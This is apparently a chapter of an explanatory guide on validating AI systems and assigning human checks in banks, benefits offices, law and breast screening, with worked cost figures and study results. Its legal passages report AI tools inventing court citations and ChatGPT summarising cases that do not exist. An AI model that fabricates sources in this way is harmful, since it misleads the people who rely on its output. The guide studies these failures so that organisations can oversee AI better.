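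The new guidance is looser about how banks achieve this. In 2011, regulators wanted each model reviewed at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing vary with the model and its use. The quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

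They also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A validator who disagrees with her own management therefore has weaker guidance to cite than she had in 2011. But a bank with a few simple models can avoid procedures that would have cost more than they were worth.

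The new guidance covers AI models except generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions of its own. It applies to a statistical model that a bank uses to score loan applicants, but if the bank has a language model read the applicants' letters, it has to work out suitable controls from its general risk-management practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, said that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

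In June, examiners were already asking banks about AI vendors, human oversight and plans for failures without waiting for new guidance, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that focuses on generative and agentic AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

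The framework does identify a weakness in the older approach. As Steptoe explains, validating a system once may not be enough if the same input can produce different outputs, or if the system's behaviour changes when someone updates the model, rewrites its instructions or alters a third party's component. A validator would need to run each test claim several times and record how often the recommendation changed. If a language model recommends approving the same file in seven runs out of ten, a single test could make it look either right or wrong.

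The OCC also calls for stronger controls where failure would have more serious consequences. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative four-tier scale that rates real-time credit decisions "critical" and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. The benefits model resembles assisted underwriting, because an officer makes the decision. But if she accepts every recommendation without opening the file, the office should validate the model as strictly as if it decided alone.

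### Public bodies and the risk owner

Governments also expect validation, but the person they put in charge of it may have an interest in the result. Under the British defence directive, the people who own the risk judge the evidence, whereas in a bank someone other than the model's owner controls the validation. A British organisation's senior officer for AI could separate the roles as banks do, but would have to write this into the organisation's own procedures.

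An independent validator can assess only the systems that are sent to her. Under the American weapons directive, whether a system is sent seems to depend first on the organisation that wants the weapon. Banks address this problem by keeping an inventory of their models. Under SR 11-7, the inventory also covered models still in development, and one party was responsible for it across the whole firm.

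For civilian agencies, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cite a 2025 document in which the US Office of Management and Budget stresses continuous validation. An agency that accepts this still has to name the person who will repeat the tests after launch, when the project team has usually moved on. The simplest safeguard is to fund the validation unit's time from the system's operating budget instead of its launch budget.

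### The person who connects the model to the office

Somebody has to fit the developer's model into the organisation that will use it. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call these people integrators and argue that researchers and the public often neglect them. When a system fails, people tend to blame its design or its users, although the fault may lie in how the integrators connected the two. The authors note that the EU's AI Act focuses on providers and deployers of AI. An organisation that copies the Act's categories could therefore easily leave integrators out.

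Müller and colleagues give an example from cryptography in the Second World War. A cipher can be mathematically very strong while its users give its secrets away. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan planned to attack Midway, partly because Japanese forces kept reusing the same codeword for the island. A year later Japan transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's full flight itinerary, which the Americans decrypted and used to shoot down his aircraft. Müller and colleagues think better integration would have taught users to vary their codewords and transmit as little as possible.

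They also identify a limit to the comparison. A navy can discover that its code has failed when the enemy acts on a secret message, but a government that goes to war on an AI system's advice cannot find out what would have happened otherwise. Their paper makes a conceptual argument about that kind of decision, so it does not show how often poor integration causes failures elsewhere. The benefits office is more like the navy, because it can reopen a claim and find the right answer.

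An integrator might miss the difference between four-weekly and monthly pay. A claimant who earns £1,200 every four weeks receives 13 payments a year, or £1,300 a month on average. If the office's software passes £1,200 to the model as monthly pay, the model understates her income by £100 and may recommend approving her claim when her income is over the limit. The model passed the developer's tests because they used correct monthly figures. An officer who compares the model's figure with the payslip will see £1,200 on both and find nothing wrong.

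To catch this, a validator has to test the whole chain, from the claimant's documents to the recommendation on the officer's screen. The office should also name the person responsible for the connection. Under SR 11-7, a model's owner had to ensure that the bank implemented the model properly. The head of claims could take on the same duty. She would have to appoint someone who understands both the payroll records and the model's inputs, and give that person time to talk to the developer and the officers before the launch.

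### Why a test elsewhere is not enough

A supplier can honestly report an accuracy figure that is wrong for the buyer. The benefits model is right on 70 per cent of self-employed claims and 95 per cent of the rest. Where one claimant in ten is self-employed, it is right on 92.5 per cent of all claims. In this office, where the share is one in five, it is right on 90 per cent. If the share were two in five, the same model would be right on 85 per cent, no better than the officer.

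A local test also has to be large enough for each group that matters. The margin of error on a measured error rate p, from a random sample of n claims, is roughly:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If the office reopens 200 closed claims at random, about 40 will come from self-employed people. If the error rate among those 40 is 30 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 44 per cent. Reopening 400 self-employed claims would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points and cost £8,000, at £20 a claim. Relying freely on the model's recommendations for self-employed claimants would cost £22,800 every month in wrongful refusals and payments.

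The people who reopen those claims should not see the model's recommendation or the original decision. Otherwise they may repeat the same error and count it as correct. The sample must include refused claims as well as paid ones.

In breast screening, an AI system passed a large test and then needed adjustment on site. A team from Google, NHS hospitals and universities first tested Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The system found more cancers than the first human reader, but it would have flagged 6.5 per cent of the women for recall, meaning further tests, compared with the reader's 5.5 per cent.

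The team then ran the system at 12 sites belonging to two London services, without letting its results affect the women's care. The system scores each case and recommends recall if the score is above a threshold. The team had set that threshold using data from 2016, but the new mammograms dated from 2023. In roughly the first two weeks, the system recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other. Both rates exceeded the team's target and the human first readers' rates, which were 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

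Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold using the new data. The system's recall rates fell to 6.7 per cent at the first service and 10 per cent at the second, while the first readers recalled 4.7 per cent at each. A single adjustment therefore did not give the system similar recall rates at the two services, even though they were in the same city.

A summary measure of accuracy would not have shown the problem. The system's score for telling breasts with cancer from those without was 0.98 in both the old data and the new, which means that if someone picked one breast of each kind at random, the system would rank the one with cancer higher about 98 times in 100. The system still ranked cases well, but the old threshold was wrong for the new data. A hospital that had repeated only the ranking test would have missed the extra recalls, each of which could mean an anxious wait and more tests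 for a healthy woman.

The older data had contained a hint of this, because the system recommended recalling 10.9 per cent of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older model. The newer model accounted for only 4,692 cases, so it had little effect on the overall result. A buyer with that model would have learned more from those cases than from the overall result.

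The team could make the correction quickly because recall rates are available as soon as the system has read the mammograms. A missed cancer may not appear for years, and the earlier test had followed women for 39 months. In the first phase, one London service contributed only 1,358 cases. At its overall cancer rate, about ten of those women would have had the disease, which is too few to establish whether the new threshold misses more cancers. The study also found that both human and AI results varied widely from week to week, which makes a gradual decline hard to spot.

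The benefits office can also track the model's refusals every week while it waits for appeals and audits. The model currently recommends refusing 420 claims a month. If only chance affected that number, it would fall between about 373 and 467 in almost every month. If it reached 500, the validator should find out why before officers rely on those refusals. The model may have deteriorated, but the cause could also be something like a local factory changing its shifts.

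### Events that should trigger a new validation

A validation result applies to one version of a model, used for one purpose on one population. The office should decide in advance which events will reopen the validation.

| Event | What may go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Errors move from one group of claimants to another | Old and new versions on the same closed claims |
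| New population | A group that the model handles badly becomes more common | A fresh sample from that group |
| New use | Different errors start to matter | Results against the outcome the new use requires |
| Change in records, rules or equipment | The same input no longer means the same thing | The data feed and any threshold |
| Change of supplier | All of the above, and confidence scores on a different scale | Everything, as for a first purchase |

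When a bank updated a model, SR 11-7 recommended running the original and adjusted versions in parallel and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the new version was no better, the bank was to expect to do more work on it before replacing the old one. The office can make the same comparison with little effort if it keeps its 400 reopened self-employed claims and a similar set from other claimants. It should not give these claims to the supplier, because a developer that knows the test can tune the model to pass it.

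The office can make this comparison only if it knows about the update. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor may switch the underlying model under a contract written before anyone considered that possibility. The firm recommends contract terms that require notice of material changes. The benefits office should ask for enough notice to finish its tests, and for the right to stay on the old version until they are done.

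A change of supplier needs the fullest test, even if the new model has the same overall accuracy as the old one. Suppose the office buys a model that is right on 80 per cent of self-employed claims and 92.5 per cent of the rest. It is still right on 900 claims out of 1,000. But it is more accurate than the old model on self-employed claims, which officers already examine, and less accurate on the rest, where officers may rely on approvals without a check. Wrongful payments among those unchecked approvals rise from 16 to 24 a month.

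Organisations do not always choose when to switch AI suppliers. During the US government's dispute with Anthropic, a unit that moved to another supplier as soon as the contract ended would have had 27 days to test the replacement before the court issued its injunction. If the unit had then regained access to Anthropic's model, it would have needed to check whether it was the same version it had tested before.

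SR 11-7 told banks to prepare for this with a contingency plan for losing a vendor's model, and to keep as much knowledge of the product in-house as possible. The vendor section of the 2026 guidance contains no such instruction, although examiners were asking about contingency plans that June. The benefits office's plan has to cover a shortage of staff. An officer who can study 200 files a month cannot decide 1,000 without a model, so the office should arrange in advance to borrow trained staff and decide which claims go first, such as those from people facing eviction. The head of claims will be under pressure to bring in the replacement model early, so the validation unit should decide when officers may start to rely on it.

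## Deciding who checks each output

Suppose the benefits office adds a language model that summarises each claimant's letters and records, so that officers do not have to read the whole file. The validation unit tests it and finds that 4 per cent of its summaries contain an error that could change a decision. The model writes 1,000 summaries a month, so about 40 will contain such an error, and only output checks can find them. The office must decide who checks the summaries, how many they check, and whether they do so before or after anyone acts on them.

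### Every output or a sample

A reviewer who reads 100 of the 1,000 summaries and notices 60 per cent of the errors in those 100 will find two or three wrong summaries. At least 37 others will stay in use, so a sample protects few of this month's claimants. Its main purpose is to warn the office if the tool gets much worse. A sample can be enough when a single error does little harm or is easy to reverse.

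Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a small set of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a larger set. This is sensible only if the contracts she tested resemble the rest.

The timing of a check depends mostly on what the office can undo. It can check a payment afterwards and recover some of the money, but it should check a refusal before the letter goes out.

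The officer who uses a summary can check it with the least extra work, since she already has the file open and knows what the decision depends on. But she also has a queue to clear, and she may have begun to form a view from the summary itself. A second person starts without that view but needs more time, because they have to learn the case first.

### The lawyer who signs

The law on court filings is unusually clear about who must check AI outputs. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges of the English High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. The National Archives' free database of judgments is one such source. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

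The judgment dealt with two cases. In the first, a trainee barrister drafted a claim against a London council for a man seeking temporary housing. She cited five cases that do not exist. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, she drafted a reply that treated the problem as citation errors, and asked the law centre, which had instructed her, to review it. The supervising solicitor told a paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it.

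The barrister denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. It referred her to her regulator but did not begin contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and because others might have failed to train and supervise her properly.

In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a bank had done his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. A judge's assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to that judge. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument.

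The High Court of Justice also placed duties on people who never see the filing. Managing partners, who run law firms, and heads of chambers, who lead groups of barristers, must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and complies with their duties when using AI. Lawyers can expect the court to ask in future hearings of this kind whether those leaders have done so. The American Bar Association's opinion similarly calls on managers to set clear policies on AI and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that staff comply with their professional obligations.

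The judges did not specify the measures. The law centre's response is a useful example because it assigns a task. Its chief executive told all his colleagues they must check every citation a barrister gives them. The centre had not previously checked barristers' citations.

### Why a clear duty has not stopped the errors

The lawyers in these cases had been warned. The Solicitors Regulation Authority published a report on AI's tendency to invent material in November 2023, and the Bar Council told barristers in January 2024 to verify what language models produce. The High Court of Justice concluded that publishing guidance alone is not enough. It listed further examples from several countries and said it could have given many more. In one, decided a week before the High Court's hearing, a former solicitor had cited 25 cases that did not exist, although he denied using AI. Ahmed and Akhter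 report in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure in England and Wales, has since set up a working group to consider changing the rules on AI in court documents.

These cases are evidence of how checking fails, but they do not establish how often it does, because courts never see the invented cases that lawyers found and deleted before filing.

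In both English cases, several people handled the papers, and each had a reason to think that checking the citations was somebody else's job. The law centre relied on its barrister's expertise, and the claimant's solicitor in the bank case relied on his client. A barrister also saw that claimant's documents and advised against the application, but apparently did not point out that any of the cases were fake. The people who found the errors had no such reason to trust the research. They were the council's solicitor, the judge's assistant and, in another of the pupil barrister's cases, a barrister from different chambers who took over the hearing.

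Checking also costs time, and the person who has to spend it may not bear the full cost of an error. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built an economic model of this choice. An expert receives advice from an AI tool and can pay to verify it, though verification is imperfect. The tool has a sound basis for its advice with probability ρ. Otherwise its advice is a coin toss, so the chance that it is right is:

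ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2

If the office's summaries fitted this pattern, a tool that was right 96 per cent of the time would have a ρ of 0.92. Eight summaries in every 100 would lack a sound basis, and four of those would be right by luck. An officer who judged the tool by its visible mistakes would therefore think it failed half as often as it did.

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable for harm is worthwhile only if it leads her to check. But a developer who is not liable has less reason to make the tool more accurate. They also find that a better tool can make things worse by stopping checks that are still worth doing.

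A simpler calculation with the office's figures shows how this could happen. Suppose that checking a summary costs £5 and catches 60 per cent of errors, and that an uncaught error costs a claimant £500. If 4 per cent of summaries are wrong, catching one error costs about £208. Suppose also that the officer treats the harm as if it were £250, because her conscience and her appraisal reflect only part of it. She will still check. If an update halves the error rate, catching one error costs about £417. The check is still worthwhile for the claimant, but the officer now has reason to skip it.

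Both versions are theoretical and don't measure how lawyers or officers behave. But they suggest that the office should not let each officer make the choice based on whether the tool seems good enough.

### Whether warnings make people check

Many organisations respond to this problem by displaying a notice that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether such measures work. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it against another source). People who doubt an answer may not check it, or may check it and still miss the error.

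General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Kıyak and colleagues had medical students use ChatGPT to help with diagnoses and showed some of them its standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning made no significant difference to how they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues found that measures directing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims it had produced.

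More specific help worked better. Kim and colleagues gave people right and wrong answers to factual questions, with or without explanations and sources. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers, but explanations made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to assess. Cabrera and colleagues found, on tasks in three fields, that people caught more of a system's errors when they had a description of where it tended to fail.

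The office could therefore replace a general warning with one based on its validation results. If the tool often leaves out income from a second job, the warning beside each summary should say so and link to the payslips. The unit that validates the tool would need to update these warnings with each new version.

There is still little evidence on how people verify AI outputs. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, only six examine verification. In the others, readers have to infer from people's final decisions whether they checked anything. Few studies involve organisations' own AI advisers in real use. Users' reports about themselves are also unreliable. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing cars found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

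### When there is too much to review

Software developers have long checked each other's work. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the shared code. With AI tools, developers can write changes much faster, but people can't read them much faster than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to help double merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month, but review did not keep up.

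| Measure | Earlier level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The share that people did review fell by less than a quarter.

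The remaining reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. This measure is imperfect because a silent approval may follow a careful reading. But reviewers who had kept their old standard would probably have found more to comment on, especially as the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

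Review thinned mainly because there was more to review. Greater trust in AI-written changes does not seem to have been the reason. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as the others. They also attracted about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. A reminder to be careful with AI code would therefore not have addressed the main cause.

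It is less clear whether the code got worse. Developers can revert a bad change, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that neither measure captures hidden defects, outages, or code that is hard to maintain. Developers also revert a bad change only if someone notices the problem, and fewer people were checking the code.

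The company had generous AI budgets and a strong push to use them, so its experience may be unusual. Studies of public code also find thin review, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents came into use, to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes made by a person with AI were closed without any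 explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

He and his colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer. The benefits office has already made that second decision for 472 low-risk approvals. Without it, some outputs will go unread as the queue grows, and those may be the ones that most need review.

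### What automated checkers can catch

The software company kept up largely by having AI tools review changes, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically. Fatigue does not affect these tools when the volume doubles, but how much they help depends on what they compare the output with.

A program could have looked up every citation in the English court cases. In the bank claim, it would have flagged the 18 cases that did not exist, but a person would still have had to read the other 27 to see whether they supported the argument. The program would also have needed to check that each reference number matched the case name, because the first fake case in the housing claim carried the real number of a case about a charity's business rates.

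A check adds much less when it draws on the same source as the output. In *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 New York case described by the High Court of Justice, the court ordered a lawyer to produce cases that nobody else could find. He asked ChatGPT, which had supplied the citations, to summarise the cases, and gave the court the result. A tribunal had suggested that users tell an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure, but the English judges did not think this would materially reduce the risk. They held that the critical safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source.

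In the benefits office, an automated checker could compare each income figure in a summary with the payslips and flag any mismatch. If it flagged 60 per cent of the 40 wrong summaries and 5 per cent of the 960 sound ones, officers would have 72 flagged summaries, 24 of them wrong. They would have time to study 72 files closely. But the other 16 errors would be among the 928 summaries that passed, and officers might read those less carefully because they had passed. The office should therefore list what the checker compares, so that officers know that a pass covers the income figures but does not rule out a missing sentence about a disabled child.

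### Why two signatures can add little

When one check seems inadequate, organisations often add another signature. How much that helps depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches. If N is the number of errors, c₁ the share that the first reviewer catches, and c₂ the share of the remainder that the second catches, the number left is:

N(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

The first reviewer catches 60 per cent of the office's 40 errors and misses 16. If the second reviewer has the same catch rate and her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, she catches 60 per cent of those 16 and leaves about 6. If she tends to miss the same errors, she might catch only 20 per cent of the 16 and leave about 13.

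| Who reviews all 1,000 summaries | Errors left | Errors the last reviewer adds | Cost per added error, at £5 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 24 | £208 |
| One reviewer and an independent second | about 6 | about 10 | about £520 |
| One reviewer and a second with similar blind spots | about 13 | about 3 | about £1,560 |

If an uncaught error costs £500, the independent second reviewer costs slightly more than she saves, and the one whose blind spots are similar to the first reviewer's costs about three times as much as she saves. The office could not tell these two apart by testing each alone, because each could catch 24 of the 40 errors. But with the reviewer who has similar blind spots, the first reviewer would already have found about 21 of those 24. To measure the overlap, a manager has to give the first and second reviewers the same files and compare what each missed,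 which is easiest with planted errors.

People who share training, a screen layout and a source of information are likely to miss the same errors. This also applies to the two people who must confirm a facial-recognition match under EU law.

A second signature can also weaken the first check, because each reviewer may put in less effort knowing the other is there, much as the law centre relied on its barrister. If both reviewers' catch rates fell from 60 to 40 per cent, they would together leave about 14 errors even if their misses were independent, only slightly fewer than one careful reviewer would leave. If each caught less than about 37 per cent, the two would leave more errors than that one reviewer.

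The office can make the second check more independent by giving the two reviewers different tasks. One could start from the summary and look for each statement in the file, which would expose anything the tool had invented. The other could read the letters before opening the summary, then look for what it left out. Neither should see the other's notes until she has finished her own check. Each should record what she compared, so that her signature refers to a specific piece of work.

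It can also limit second readings to the files where they are worth the money. Officers already decide the 200 self-employed claims from the file, so they need not rely on the summaries. For the 472 low-risk approvals, checking a sample after payment should be enough as long as the error rate stays low. Among the 328 other refusals, an independent second reading makes most sense for claimants who could lose their homes, because an error would harm them by well over the £520 it costs to catch one.

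## Deciding who settles disagreements

An officer who carefully checks a recommended refusal will sometimes conclude that the model is wrong. If the office has not decided whose judgment prevails, she may have found an error but cannot correct it. The office can choose from seven adjudication procedures and use different ones for different kinds of claim.

| Procedure | Time it takes | Where it fits |
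|---|---|---|
| The person prevails | Seconds | Errors are easy to reverse, or the person knows something the record lacks |
| The machine prevails | Seconds | The question has a measurable answer, and the machine has tested better |
| Either can trigger the cautious action | Seconds | One kind of error is much worse than the other |
| A supervisor decides | Minutes to hours | The dispute is about what the organisation's policy means |
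| A third person or panel decides | Minutes to days | Errors in both directions are costly |
| Another AI decides | Seconds | There are too many disputes for people, and someone has tested the second system on disputed cases |
| The case waits for more evidence | Days to weeks | The evidence exists, and delay does little harm |

### What each procedure demands

Giving either the person or the machine the final say is fast because nobody else has to review the case. This is why pilots follow their collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with the controller. An organisation can also limit the machine's final say to the cases it handles best. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a method in which an AI system decides whether a woman needs further tests if its prediction is confident, and two radiologists read the mammogram if it is not.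 No person reads the confident cases, so nobody can dispute the AI's decisions, and their safety depends on testing whether confident predictions are usually right.

If either the human or the machine can trigger the cautious action, nobody has to work out which is correct. In the benefits office's figures above, paying every disputed claim cost less than always following the officer or always following the model. But people have to agree on which action is cautious. Holding fire is usually the cautious choice for a commander, though not if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. The organisation must also be able to handle the extra alarms. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, note that such rules remove the need for arbitration in breast screening but lead to many recalls, few of which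 find cancer.

A version that takes fewer resources lets either the human readers or the AI trigger a review. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women in the German screening programme. A high AI score sent a case to a meeting of two readers and a programme director, even if neither reader had seen a problem. This raised the number of cases discussed at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. Each additional cancer found therefore took about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls.

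A supervisor can decide quickly and bind the officer, but she knows less about the claim and may have her own target for clearing the queue. She is better placed to settle disputes about policy, such as what counts as a reasonable effort to find work. If she has authority over the policy, she can record her ruling so that the next claimant in the same position gets the same answer.

Using another AI as the arbiter keeps the procedure fast, but the second system makes its own errors. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* examined a system that scored the suspicious areas that had led human readers to recall women. At the lowest cutoff, letting the system cancel recalls would have prevented 30 per cent of the false ones. It would also have reduced the share of cancers caught from 96.7 to 91.1 per cent, missing about 17 more of the 305 cancers. If a benefits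 office bought a second model trained on the same past decisions as the first, it might mostly repeat the first model's outputs.

Waiting for evidence is best when a letter from an employer would settle the disagreement. The wait needs a deadline and a rule for what happens in the meantime, because for a claimant without an income, a long wait has much the same effect as a refusal. The office could pay her provisionally and recover the money if the letter doesn't support her claim.

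### How accurate an arbiter has to be

If A is the number of claims on which the officer and the model are both right, D the number of disputes, and q the share of disputes that the arbiter decides correctly, the number of correct decisions is:

A + qD

In the earlier example with independent errors, A is 765 and D is 220. A perfect arbiter would produce 985 correct decisions, and one who is right in 75 per cent of disputes would produce 930. The model alone gets 900 right, so an arbiter must be right in more than about 61 per cent of disputes to improve on it.

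If the officer and the model get the same 50 cases wrong, they are both right in 800 and disagree in 150, so even a perfect arbiter reaches only 950 correct decisions. An arbiter who is right in 75 per cent of disputes reaches about 912, and she needs to be right in more than 67 per cent to beat the model alone.

It is easy to outperform the model alone. If the officer's and the model's errors are independent, the earlier rule, under which the officer decides disputes over self-employed claims and the model decides the rest, produces 930 correct decisions without an arbiter. The officer is right in 71 per cent of disputes over self-employed claims, and the model is right in 77 per cent of the others. An arbiter who is right in 75 per cent of both groups would get three more decisions right than this rule does in the first group and three fewer in the second.

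Some disputes matter more than others because wrongful refusals cost more than wrongful payments. Under its reliance rules, the office lets officers accept 472 low-risk approvals unexamined, so about 82 of the 220 disputes never arise. Suppose officers judge the remaining claims as accurately as they do unaided, and an arbiter costs £20 a claim and is right in 75 per cent of disputes, whether or not the claim is valid. The table shows, to the nearest £100, how the monthly cost of the remaining 138 disputes then depends on how the office settles them.

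| Dispute | Claims | Pay them all | Refuse them all | Ask the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not self-employed: model would refuse, officer would pay | 66 | £9,100 | £10,200 | £6,200 |
| Self-employed: model would refuse, officer would pay | 39 | £1,700 | £15,300 | £5,000 |
| Self-employed: model would pay, officer would refuse | 33 | £4,100 | £6,300 | £3,300 |

The office should send 99 of these disputes to the arbiter. It should pay the other 39 immediately, because the officer is usually right about them and a fallible arbiter would reverse many good decisions. Arbitration saves the most where paying everyone and refusing everyone cost about the same, because neither rule works well in those cases.

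These results depend on the arbiter being right 75 per cent of the time, a rate the office has to measure on disputed claims. Someone who is right on 85 per cent of ordinary claims may do much worse on disputed ones, because the claims on which an officer and a model disagree are probably harder than average.

### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

The largest test of people arbitrating between a person and an AI comes from breast screening. In the NHS programme, two specialists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests, and arbiters settle their disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing the second reader with Google's AI system.

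They began with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and records of who had developed cancer within 39 months. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI was not designed to read, such as those with implants, and 44 with insufficient or conflicting records, which left 45,602 women.

The team then put every woman's case through two workflows. The human arm used both readers' original decisions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Each centre's own rule determined which cases needed arbitration. The first centre arbitrates only when the two readings differ, and the second whenever either reading favours recall.

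Twenty-two accredited readers arbitrated the resulting 8,732 cases in pairs. Only one had used AI before, so their training included 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the correct answer. Each pair looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round before seeing the earlier opinions. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's images, which had boxes around suspicious areas but no scores. Each pair reached a joint decision.

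Replacing the second reader halved the number of initial readings but increased arbitrations by 53 per cent, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at the first centre, from 891 to 2,158, and by 22 per cent at the second, from 2,558 to 3,125. The second centre's increase was smaller partly because it already arbitrated every proposed recall.

Kelly and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated the change at five British screening services. Arbitration readings rose by 60 per cent, from 7,740 to 12,408, while total reading time fell by 32 per cent, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an initial reading. Warren and colleagues report a 40 per cent saving and say they made the same assumption, but their counts of readings and arbitrations imply about 34 per cent. Either way, work shifts towards arbiters, who may be scarcer than readers. Kelly and colleagues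 note that some services let radiographers make initial readings but not arbitrate.

Arbitration also changed which women the programme would recall. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall, and sensitivity is the share of cancers for which it recalls the woman. An interval cancer is one that causes symptoms after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment.

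| | Human arm before | Human arm after | AI arm before | AI arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

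The "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reading favoured it, so they also show what would happen if one reading were enough to trigger a recall. Without arbitration, the AI arm would have recalled about 117 more women who had cancer or later developed it. It would also have recalled about 3,900 more women who neither had cancer nor later developed it, or 33 for each additional cancer case. Few screening services could offer that many extra appointments, and the recalls would worry healthy women.

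After arbitration, the AI arm was no worse than the human arm by the study's standard, which allowed a difference of up to five percentage points. But most of the AI's advantage on later cancers disappeared. Kelly and colleagues' simulation had predicted that replacing the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7 per cent. When people arbitrated, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies covered different groups of women, but the contrast is a reason to distrust forecasts of an AI's benefit that rely on simulated arbiters.

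### Why the arbiters overruled correct recalls

In 93 cases, the arbiters overruled the AI's recommendation to recall a woman with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 appeared between appointments, and the next screening found the remaining 52.

Specialists had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those cases, only the cancer in 24, and both the cancer and a harmless area in 20. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

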